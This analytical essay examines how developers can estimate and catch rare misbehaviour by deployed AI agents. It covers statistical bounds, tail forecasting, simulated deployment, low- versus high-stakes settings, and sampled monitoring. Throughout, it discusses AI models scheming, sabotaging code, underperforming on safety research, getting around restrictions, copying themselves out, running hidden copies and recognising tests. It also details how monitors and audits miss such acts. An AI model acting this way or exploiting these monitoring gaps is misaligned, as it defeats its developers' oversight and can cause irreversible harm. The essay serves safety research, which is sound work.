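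Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's August report focuses too much on intentional harm, and cites the events at OpenAI as a case of mostly incidental harm. The criticism is fair about emphasis, but Anthropic's April definition of the threat did include harm that was only a side effect of a misaligned act, though it excluded honest mistakes.

This reply preserves the argument from scale, but the agent it describes is not scheming, and does not save its misconduct for sessions where it would go unnoticed. If it took harmful shortcuts in one in 1,000 of the 10 million daily sessions, that would be 10,000 sessions a day, and the developer would very likely notice. Noticing the habit might not be enough to remove it, however. Anthropic added training against this behaviour after seeing it in early versions of Mythos Preview, and in June it found that Mythos 5 still got around restrictions about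 as often as Mythos Preview did.

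## Whether the rate can be measured before release

If an agent took a harmful shortcut in one session in 1,000, a test of 5,000 sessions would contain about five cases, so its developer would very likely see the behavior before release. At the worked example's rate of one in a billion sessions, the same test would almost certainly contain no cases, and the developer would have to decide how reassuring that result is.

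### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer tests n independent sessions and finds nothing. If the true per-session rate is q, the chance of a clean result is (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−qn). By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−qn) equal to 0.05 gives a qn of about 3, so the highest rate that the test fails to rule out is about

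3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. The table applies the rule to a developer that runs 10 million sessions a day.

| Clean sessions | Time to run them | Highest rate not ruled out | Successes a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 43 seconds | 1 in 1,700 | 6,000 |
| 1 million | 2.4 hours | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
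| 300 million | 30 days | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 |
| 3 billion | 300 days | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

Ruling out a rate of one in 100 million takes a month of use at full deployment volume. The developer could treat the first month after release as the test, but any harm during that month would be real.

To keep the chance of one or more successes below about 1%, the success rate per session, q, has to be below 0.01 divided by the number of sessions the developer will ever run. Showing this with 95% confidence by counting alone takes 300 test sessions without a success for every session in deployment. A deployment record without a success isn't enough to rule out later ones either. After a billion such sessions, the upper bound on q at the same confidence is three in a billion, and at that rate the next billion sessions would have a 95% chance of containing a success.

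The true rate may be far below this upper bound. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make such a side effect look more common than it is. Finding no harmful acts in 5,000 test sessions is therefore no reason to expect 6,000 a day.

According to the same paper, the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. For an AI developer, the subgroup that matters is sessions with wide permissions. If a million clean test sessions include only 1,000 of these, the upper bound on the rate for them is three in 1,000, and the other 999,000 sessions don't lower it.

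The rule also holds only if the tester would notice a bad result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the people or programs that grade the test sessions miss half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they miss all of them because the sabotage looks like honest work, the test puts no bound on the rate.

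### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting bad outputs doesn't show how likely each query was to produce one. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so one query may have a one-in-a-trillion chance of a bad answer and another a one-in-1,000 chance, even though a single answer to each would probably look harmless. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues used these differences to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test itself.

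The researchers first estimate the probability p that each test query produces the bad output, then look at how p rises among the ten riskiest queries as queries get rarer. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many kinds of data, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The table shows an invented case in which the factor is 0.6.

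| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Its chance of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 6 in a million |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 7.5% |

A developer that ran 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. But it could forecast from the first two rows that 100,000 queries would include one with a 7.5% chance of failure.

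Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across such tests, the forecast was too low about a third of the time. They also tried the method on misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself. The forecasts were good there too, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability of the misaligned choice. But the researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

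The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues think forecasting for billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation". This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, so the pattern would have to hold over twice the distance on a logarithmic scale.

A larger difficulty is that the test may lack the kind of query that is riskiest in use. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, forecasts of this type are usually too high, which is the safe direction, but they are too low when the test set misses a rare failure mode that appears in use. Suppose one input in 10 million contains a phrase that makes a model hostile. A test of a million inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. The ten riskiest queries in the test would then all be ordinary ones, and the line through them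 would not reflect the phrase's effect.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such errors with real prompts. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one case by a factor of about 60.

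They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In one experiment a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, so the original forecast was badly wrong. Training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But the training data included the rare attacks, and the researchers tested the model only on the kinds of task they had trained it on. A developer that does not know what triggers its model's worst behaviour cannot put those triggers in the training data. Schwarzer and Niekum say that if behaviour on common inputs carries little information about behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster based only on common inputs can succeed.

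### Making failures more common on purpose

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get around the shortage of failures by producing them deliberately. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves much more often. They then sample answers from it, and the more the alteration raised an answer's probability, the less weight they give that answer. This is *importance sampling*, an old technique for estimating the chance of rare events.

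Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully one time in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives every harmful answer 1,000 times as often, for a total of one time in ten. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a case because it was 1,000 times as likely to appear, so the estimate is 0.05 cases in 500 samples, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

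The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The experiments also show that testing one answer per request misses most of the requests that can produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers sampled one answer to each, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 to each. The risk also depended heavily on wording. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that to 19%.

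This method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester usually lacks. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models answering single queries, without extended reasoning or tools. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling with agents in mind, notes that the unsafe version may seldom produce a kind of failure that the original does. The few examples found then carry very large importance weights and make the estimate unstable. If none are found, the estimate omits that kind of failure. This is a serious concern for scheming, because a model altered to be openly harmful may be a poor guide to one that causes harm covertly. Schwarzer and Niekum add that inducing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even in a test.

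*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's answers. It sends the model 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produced the most extreme answers, and varies them until it has a new set of prompts whose answers are all at least that extreme. It then repeats the process, and each round reaches behaviour ten times rarer than the last.

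For example, the researchers estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a medium reasoning setting, would produce an answer longer than 6,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Three rounds of selection raised the minimum length to 492, then 1,022, then 2,243 tokens. About 23% of the final set exceeded 6,000. The estimate, which used 3,700 prompts, is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about one in 4,300. Sending the same number of prompts directly would have produced about one such answer on average, too few for a good estimate.

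The method has so far measured only how often models give excessively long and repetitive answers. Its prompts are also artificial strings of tokens drawn with the help of a second model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use.

RARETRAP would be even harder to apply to scheming, because it reaches a rare event by selecting milder versions of it first. A 2,000-token answer, for example, is partway to a 6,000-token one. But a schemer waiting for an opportunity may do its ordinary work perfectly well, so there may be no slightly worse answers for RARETRAP to select. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have a similar weakness, since they depend on some queries coming measurably closer to failure than others.

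### Replaying past traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that uses real conversations because artificial prompts are a poor guide to real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes one of the model's responses and everything after it, and has the new model write that response instead. An automated grader counts the bad responses, and OpenAI uses the count to forecast their rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI takes the same measurements on real traffic and compares them with the forecast.

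The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is good accuracy for behaviour that often occurs only a few times in 100,000 responses. The simulation usually predicted the direction of change correctly when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases. In the categories where OpenAI could compare it with tests built from difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. It did less well when compared with simply assuming that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than that assumption, partly because many rates had barely changed.

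OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. It attributes most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and expects to be able to reduce them.

Better engineering alone will not solve the problem of rare events. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, behaviour just below that limit could occur almost 50 times a day. OpenAI acknowledges that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. It suggests oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling,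 much as importance sampling does with answers.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and services that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore took about 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents and used another model to simulate realistic results for the agent's commands, drawing on the original code and records of past results. An automated judge trying to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Even with realistic simulations, if all 120,000 records showed no scheming, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of one in 40,000 on the rate.

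The paper also warns against taking its results as evidence that the method would still work after a "step-change" in affordances. Past conversations contain only what people asked an older model to do with the tools it had. If a company lets its new agents release software without approval, the old records won't show how the new model uses that permission. This is a severe limit when measuring scheming, because new permissions create new opportunities to scheme.

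### Whether the methods apply to scheming

These methods assume that behaviour in testing and in use comes from the same process. This is often reasonable for ordinary faults. A model that misuses its browser in one conversation in 3,000 will probably do so at a similar rate in a fair sample of conversations. But a schemer's behaviour depends on whether it has an opportunity to scheme, and a representative sample will contain very few such opportunities.

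In the worked example, a million ordinary test sessions would contain ten opportunities. The instances would recognise one of them and have a 1% chance of acting on it, so the test would have only about a 1% chance of containing an attempt. If the developer was 1% confident before the test that the model was a schemer of this kind, a clean result should lower that confidence to 0.99%.

A developer can do much better by staging opportunities than by waiting for them. It can measure how often the model takes the staged ones and combine the result with its own count of how often real ones arise. In the worked example, an instance acts in one in 1,000 of the sessions that contain an opportunity. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests in which the model never acted would rule that rate out. Keeping the risk over 100 days below about 1% requires the model to act on no more than one in 10,000 of the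 opportunities it recognises. Showing this would take 30,000 tests in which the model recognised the opportunity and did not act, which a large developer could easily run.

The calculation is reliable only if the model takes the tests for real opportunities, since a schemer that recognised them as tests would pass all 30,000. The tests also have to be varied, because 30,000 versions of one scenario are much weaker evidence than 30,000 independent scenarios. OpenAI's replayed conversations seem fairly realistic, as GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. But they are realistic because they are ordinary, and ordinary conversations seldom give a schemer an opportunity. Adding a tempting opportunity to each one may make them less realistic.

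Even convincing tests can miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic has run four exercises to test its auditing methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic reports that auditing succeeded in the first three, although an automated audit without human help found only seven of ten models that had instructions to behave oddly. In the fourth, the audit missed a model that Anthropic had trained to put flaws into code after several sessions had shared a memory file, even though Anthropic had not trained it to conceal its behavior or to avoid mentioning it in unfamiliar situations.

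Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its view that an audit may overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. The audit did not include the trigger, so a larger audit of the same design would also have missed the behaviour. Anthropic therefore gives audits less weight as evidence about narrow triggers and relies more on monitoring and on trial use by its own staff.

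Trial use would not have exposed this model either, because the trigger was also absent from Anthropic's normal internal work. Anthropic correctly points out that a real model with the same flaw would therefore do no harm unless the work changed, for instance through a new tool. But companies often change their tools. If Anthropic gave its agents a shared memory file, the rate of sabotage could rise from zero to a high level in a day without any change to the model's weights. Clean sessions from before the change would not count towards n, so the developer would have to restart testing with the new tool.

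## Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

A developer that cannot rule out a rare failure before release may still be able to correct it afterwards by noticing the first few cases and retraining the model. Whether this approach is acceptable depends on how much damage those first cases do. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a *low-stakes* setting as one in which people care very little about any small number of a system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

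In a *high-stakes* setting, a single act or a few can do serious, irreversible harm. This excludes an agent destroying the only draft of a memo, which is permanent but minor, or taking a shop's website down for an hour, which is costly but recoverable.

Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize control of resources from people, which excludes some settings where ordinary mistakes are small. If the systems could do either, the developer would no longer be able to correct them.

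### The formal version

Christiano also stated the definition mathematically, using three quantities:

- *T* is the total number of decisions the AI makes.
- *ρ* (rho) is a limit on how much any one decision can matter. It bounds the difference in value between the best and worst choices, supposing that the AI makes every later decision well.
- *k* is the delay, counted in decisions. By the time the AI makes a decision, it has trained on everything up to k decisions earlier.

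The goal is for the AI's total result to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

O(ρk√T)

The O means that the shortfall is at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T. The product ρk is the most damage the AI can do before retraining catches up, and the bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. Suppose ρ is $1 and both k and the fixed multiple are 1. Over a million decisions, the total shortfall is at most $1,000, or a tenth of a cent per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most $10,000, or a hundredth of a cent per decision.

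Good average behaviour is enough in a low-stakes setting because the developer can train on decisions as they arise and does not have to anticipate the difficult ones. When people start using the model for something new, it may behave badly for a while, but this does little harm before retraining corrects it.

In the mathematical argument, a decision's shortfall is how much worse it is than the decision an aligned model would have made, assuming in both cases that all later decisions are aligned. The value of the actual choice at one step equals the value of the aligned choice at the next, so the intermediate terms cancel when the shortfalls are added up. The sum is the difference in value between aligned decisions throughout and the AI's actual decisions. A training method that keeps this sum small therefore keeps the total loss small.

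The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. It has a guarantee of this kind if the errors are a *convex* function of the weights, shaped like a bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in. A neural network's errors are not convex in its weights, so the argument is only heuristic for real models. Christiano replies that if training fails to find the best weights, this holds back the aligned model as well as the actual one. Besides, anyone who proposes a way to align AI already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one.

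This is a reasonable reply, but the argument also assumes that the developer can score every decision correctly, and Christiano acknowledges that some consequences take years to appear. If a scheming model's sabotage looks like good work, it earns a good score and retraining reinforces it.

### More instances mean a larger k

Christiano's definition treats the decisions as a single sequence and does not mention many instances working at once, so any claim about how parallel deployment affects it is an inference. Suppose retraining takes 30 days and no decision can do more than $1 of damage.

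| Decisions a day | k | Most damage before retraining catches up | Retraining delay that would keep k at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | 30 days |
| 100,000 | 3 million | $3 million | 7 hours |
| 10 million | 300 million | $300 million | 4 minutes |

A loss of $30,000 would barely affect a company worth $1 billion, but a loss of $300 million would take nearly a third of its value. Adding instances can therefore mean that a setting is no longer low-stakes, even though no single decision can do more damage than before.

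This does not always happen, because the value at stake may grow too. If 10,000 instances each serve a different customer, ρk may stay the same share of the total, but it will not if they all edit one company's software. The $300 million is also a maximum, reached only if every decision in the month is as bad as possible. If one decision in a billion is bad, the expected number of bad decisions in a month is 0.3.

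*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses two quantities that help with cases between these extremes. One is ε (epsilon), the share of a model's decisions that are errors. The other is Z, the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, which is one or a few in a high-stakes setting. If the model makes k decisions before retraining, the expected number of errors is εk. With ε at one in 100,000, that is 0.3 errors when k is 30,000 and 3,000 when k is 300 million. If Z is 1,000, the smaller deployment has a wide margin and the larger one has none.

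Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine a developer that deliberately keeps the setting low-stakes for an AI research agent. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre, which limits how many coordinated actions the agent can take. Even in this setting, Buhl and colleagues say, the developer needs an effective way to update multiple copies of the model. Retraining does little good if thousands of instances keep running the old weights.

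The delay also includes the time it takes to notice a problem. The Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest of the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July went undetected for roughly three months. At 10 million decisions a day, taking 90 days to notice a problem and 30 to retrain would make k 1.2 billion. A company can shorten the delay after discovery by immediately withdrawing the model or its permissions, so slow discovery is usually the harder problem.

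### What delay costs

Christiano's bound, which grows with k√T, is looser than it needs to be. According to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the best possible guarantee for convex losses with a constant delay k grows with √(kT). When k is 300 million, that is smaller by a factor of about 17,000.

The difference determines whether the bound is useful at this scale. No system can lose more than ρT, the loss from making every decision as badly as possible. Ignoring constant factors, Christiano's bound is lower than ρT only once T exceeds k², which takes about 25 million years at 10 million decisions a day with a 30-day delay. The tighter bound is lower than ρT once T exceeds k, which takes 30 days.

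After 3,000 days with a 30-day delay, the tighter bound limits the average shortfall to a tenth of ρ per decision, whether the AI makes 1,000 decisions a day or 10 million. A developer that watches only the average might therefore see no reason to worry about adding instances, even though the limit on the *total* shortfall is 10,000 times as high at the larger volume.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to the loss when inputs come from a steady random source, but multiplies it when an adversary may choose them. Ordinary customers keep changing what they ask for, even though they are not adversaries. A developer that gives its agents new tools every month should not assume that the inputs will stay steady either.

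### When the first success decides

In the worked example, with 10 million sessions a day, one harmful act succeeds every 100 days on average. If the company can repair each one for $50,000, the expected cost is about $180,000 a year, which is tolerable for a business of that size. When the company discovers a successful act, it can also look for similar ones, reverse them, and retrain the model so that the next success is less likely. Anthropic reasons this way about many of the threats it considers, where it thinks it could reverse the damage or that the damage is small compared with the benefit of catching a misaligned act.

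If a single success causes irreversible and catastrophic harm, the same rate gives a 63% chance of catastrophe in the first 100 days. The success is still informative, but too late to prevent the harm, so only failed attempts can serve as useful warnings.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* why the usual mathematical guarantees don't carry over to high-stakes settings. Under those guarantees, the average loss per decision approaches zero, but the total can grow forever. For example, an algorithm that makes √T serious mistakes in T decisions makes 1,000 in the first million and 10,000 in the first 100 million. Its error rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, which is good progress if it is sorting email but worthless if any of those mistakes is fatal.

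Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. They require the *total* extra chance of catastrophe, compared with a human or other mentor, to approach zero, and prove that this is impossible in general without heavy supervision. In the worst case, an algorithm that queries its mentor for help less and less often is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

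They also show, more hopefully, that an algorithm can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help ever more rarely, if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions. This requires that an action safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and that the learner is honest. The agent in this model does not know what is dangerous and asks when it is unsure, whereas a schemer would know that an act was harmful and choose not to ask. Against a schemer, something other than the schemer has to decide which actions need approval.

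A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), adds that the algorithm's settings have to depend on the total number of decisions it will make if the total risk is to approach zero. Caution that is adequate for a million decisions may be inadequate for a billion. A developer that multiplies its instances by 1,000 therefore has to tighten its safeguards in advance, without waiting for the average behaviour to get worse.

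### Sorting the ways a model could do harm

Of the six pathways in Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, some are low-stakes and others are high-stakes. The middle column of the table follows Anthropic's descriptions. The last column is mostly inference, although Anthropic wrote that most harm from undermining particular projects would be reversible if it caught the acts reasonably quickly.

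| What the model might do | Acts needed for serious harm | Could the company recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Quietly underperform on safety research | Very many small ones | Yes, if it notices the pattern |
| Undermine particular safety projects | A few well-chosen ones | Mostly, if it finds them soon enough |
| Plant weaknesses in code | Careful planning, many attempts or both | Yes, until something exploits a weakness |
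| Corrupt the training data of future models | More data than one session can produce | Yes, until a corrupted model does serious harm |
| Copy itself out of the company | One successful escape | It could not recall the copy |
| Keep itself running inside without permission | One successful launch | Yes, unless the hidden copy does something irreversible first |

Corrupting training data is more dangerous than its place in the table suggests, because a developer in a low-stakes setting relies on retraining to correct its model, and a model that corrupts the data interferes with that retraining. If a model can do this quickly, the setting does not meet Christiano's definition of low-stakes.

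By August, Anthropic had added two pathways outside the company, in which a model undermines research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. The second could be low-stakes or high-stakes, because some government decisions, such as regulations, can be reversed and others, such as missile launches, cannot.

Anthropic's main form of monitoring is *asynchronous*, meaning that it examines a model's actions after they happen. Anthropic's April assessment called this "an unsuitable mitigation" for unrecoverable actions. These need a *blocking safeguard*, a check that an action must pass before it takes effect.

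Anthropic limited how fast data could leave sensitive systems, so copying several terabytes of weights would take longer and be easier to notice. A second employee had to approve requests for access to the weights. For the most autonomous internal work, Anthropic used sandboxes or classifiers that could block an action. It had not evaluated the sandboxes or the classifiers against the six pathways, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two, because the model had already got past earlier versions to do harmless things.

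Anthropic rated every monitoring and security measure as only a "weak" mitigating factor against a model copying itself out or running without permission. It rated monitoring as "moderate" against a model undermining particular projects or planting weaknesses in code. The two cases where a single success matters most were therefore among those with the weakest safeguards.

Anthropic partly answered this by arguing that an escape would do limited damage, in effect treating an irreversible act as a low-stakes one. Mythos Preview would have to pay for or steal computing power and keep itself running undetected, which was probably near or beyond the limits of its ability. Anthropic also suggested that the benefit of catching an escape attempt arguably outweighed the damage a successful one would do.

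That is legitimate if the damage is limited, since a permanent act isn't necessarily a catastrophe. But Anthropic also pointed out that an escaped copy would give criminals another place to steal the weights from, even if the model failed to run itself. The harm could then depend on the skill of whoever found the copy.

### Anthropic's August argument about irreversible threats

In August, Anthropic addressed irreversible harm separately in Claim 5.3, which covers harm that misalignment could cause when models are used inside Anthropic, if the misalignment is already known or confined to particular contexts. Anthropic argued that such irreversible harm would most likely come from a model copying itself out of the company or keeping itself running inside it, and that the company would probably contain either one before it led to catastrophe. A different claim covers reversible threats and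 relies on catching at least one of several attempts.

Mowshowitz objects to each step. Concentrating on two pathways makes sense only if Anthropic's list of eight represents the real dangers well, which Mowshowitz doubts. A company's success in defending against the threats it listed is poor evidence about threats it did not think of. This is a strong objection, because an irreversible act outside the list needs to succeed only once.

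Mowshowitz is also unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and rejects the argument that it could contain the harm afterwards. Mowshowitz sees no reason to presume that an escape by Anthropic's internal Model 2 would not be "quite bad", and suspects that Anthropic's conclusion depends partly on a high threshold for what counts as catastrophic.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on copying. Once a copy is on a computer that Anthropic doesn't control, the company can't delete it, and any limit on the damage depends on what the model or its new owners can do. Anthropic's confidence therefore has to come mainly from preventing the escape. Anthropic's case is stronger for a hidden copy on its own computers, because it can switch that copy off.

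Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic would probably detect an internal deployment of the kind it describes, but only because the description is so narrow. In April, the category covered only *persistent* deployments. Anthropic counted deployments lasting less than a few days under a separate category, undermining particular projects, where it relied heavily on being able to reverse the harm. But a hidden copy might need only an hour to do something irreversible. Anthropic recognised the danger of fast attacks such as stealing weights or tampering with the last stages of its monitoring.

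### Harm that becomes permanent with time

When harm can be undone only if somebody finds it in time, whether a setting is low-stakes depends on how quickly harm is discovered. Suppose two companies deploy identical models with identical permissions, and at each company a model succeeds at a harmful act once every 100 days. Each act becomes irreversible after 30 days, and the chance of discovering it is the same each day. If the first company takes ten days on average to discover an act, about 5% of the acts go undiscovered for too long, and it suffers an irreversible harm about once every five and a half years. If the second company takes 90 days on average, about 72% go undiscovered for too long, and it suffers two or three irreversible harms a year.

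A few late discoveries do not matter much if the harm stays recoverable. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the total delay across all decisions, so quick feedback on most of them can make up for slow feedback on a few. It cannot make up for a delay that makes harm permanent. A schemer would also have reason to prefer acts that take a long time to discover, so the average delay for ordinary mistakes could greatly underestimate the delay for scheming.

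### Slow decline

Christiano thought that a low-stakes setting could still be unsafe. In one of his examples, the world has so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision matters much, but if people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can still get steadily worse without anyone correcting them.

Retraining does not help if the scores it uses leave out the harm. Suppose each of 10 million daily sessions does one cent of damage that nobody counts. The loss is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. It grows in proportion to the number of sessions, not the square root of that number, because retraining never penalizes the damage. A reviewer would not call any of these sessions an opportunity for serious harm.

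Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their proposal to train an AI to be honest by having a second AI look for flaws in its answers. The method might miss research papers that are true but subtly misleading, and they say other methods may be needed to catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

Quiet underperformance on safety research is the closest of Anthropic's pathways to Christiano's example. In April, Anthropic argued that a model that underperformed rarely and slightly might escape notice but would do little harm, and that frequent, severe underperformance would attract the attention of researchers who closely watch the quality of its work. For projects that were an employee's main priority, Anthropic did not expect selective underperformance to more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment or safeguard correctly.

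Mowshowitz agrees that the effects are probably too small to be a serious problem now, and that Anthropic would probably catch deliberate underperformance over time. But he thinks a model might also do worse work because it lacks motivation, which would be harder to catch and already happens to some extent.

Anthropic's argument also weakens as use grows. A researcher judges the work in front of them, so when the company runs 10 million research sessions instead of 1,000, a 1% loss in quality is no easier for any one researcher to notice, but the total loss is 10,000 times as large.

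## What monitoring by sampling can catch when attempts are rare

Retraining a model after its first failures works only if somebody notices them. A developer with 10 million sessions a day can't have people read them all, and having another model read them takes a lot of computing power, so developers often review a sample. A sample can easily miss harmful attempts as rare as those in the worked example, where instances make about one in every 100 million sessions, or one every ten days.

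### The chance of catching at least one attempt

Suppose a developer reviews a random 5% of its sessions. Its monitor has a *recall* of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the harmful sessions it reads. The chance of catching any one attempt is

d = share of sessions reviewed × recall = 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%

If the attempts are independent, the chance of missing m of them in a row is (1 − d)^m, so the chance of catching at least one is

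1 − (1 − d)^m

| Attempts | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 17 | 50% |
| 74 | 95% |
| 113 | 99% |

On average, the developer misses 24 attempts before it catches one. In the worked example, it should expect ten attempts in 100 days, so it has about a one-in-three chance of catching at least one in that time. Its first catch would take 250 days on average, and two or three attempts would probably have succeeded by then.

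A monitor with perfect recall would raise d only from 4% to 5%, whereas reviewing every session with the current monitor would raise it to 80%. A cheaper, less accurate monitor can therefore be the better choice. If it costs a tenth as much per session and has 60% recall, the same budget covers half the sessions, and d rises to 30%.

A recall of 80% is within the range that Anthropic measured in April 2026. One of its main monitors flagged 97% of the sabotage attempts in SHADE-Arena when the model under test reasoned in writing. It flagged only five of seven real internal transcripts that Anthropic had picked out for reckless behaviour or security risk. With so few transcripts, that result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

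Recall also depends on how many chances the monitor has to catch an attempt, and a single harmful act may offer only one. A second Anthropic monitor, which read only the model's output, flagged 72% of invented examples of misaligned reasoning when it saw one output at a time. If a plot needs three such outputs and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the monitor has a 98% chance of flagging at least one.

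Agents' records work in a similar way, because each new request to the model usually includes what the agent has already done. Suppose a monitor reads a random 25% of an agent's actions, along with everything that led up to each one. If the agent takes nine more actions after a harmful one, there is a 94% chance that the monitor reads at least one of the ten and so sees the harmful act. At a review rate of 0.2%, the chance is 2%. If the agent stops straight after the harmful act, the chance of seeing it is just the review rate.

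### When the misses have a common cause

The formula overestimates the chance of catching an attempt if the developer tends to miss several attempts for the same reason. Suppose the developer reviews every session from 5% of its employees and none from the others, which still covers about 5% of sessions. If one employee's set-up causes all ten attempts, the chance of catching any of them is about 5%, instead of 34%. Choosing each session independently at random avoids this problem and requires no more review.

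Recall can fail in the same way. A monitor with 80% recall may miss a random fifth of attempts, or it may always catch four kinds of attempt in five and never catch the fifth kind. In the second case, if a model's instances all make the same kind of attempt, the chance of catching at least one can't exceed 80%, however many attempts they make. If 5% of sessions are reviewed, that chance is 78% after 74 attempts, compared with 95% if the misses are random. Since instances share their weights and often their instructions, the developer should expect their attempts to be similar.

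Mowshowitz argues that if the later stages of Anthropic's monitoring lost real cases more or less at random, that would be worrying but probably fine, because enough would remain to reveal the problem. Losing them in predictable patterns would be much worse. This is right for a model that attacks often, but if there are only ten attempts, even random losses could leave too few to reveal the problem.

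### Real attempts among false alarms

A flag is useful only if somebody works out what it means. In April, Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and presumably almost none of the flagged traffic was sabotage. The developer in the example would review 50 million sessions in 100 days. At the same flag rate, it would get 500,000 flags, which would include 0.4 attempts on average.

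People can't examine 5,000 flags a day with much care, so Anthropic uses a second stage of filtering. In April this stage removed 95% of the flags and then summarised the most concerning transcripts, so that about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. In the example, the 95% cut alone would still leave 250 flags a day.

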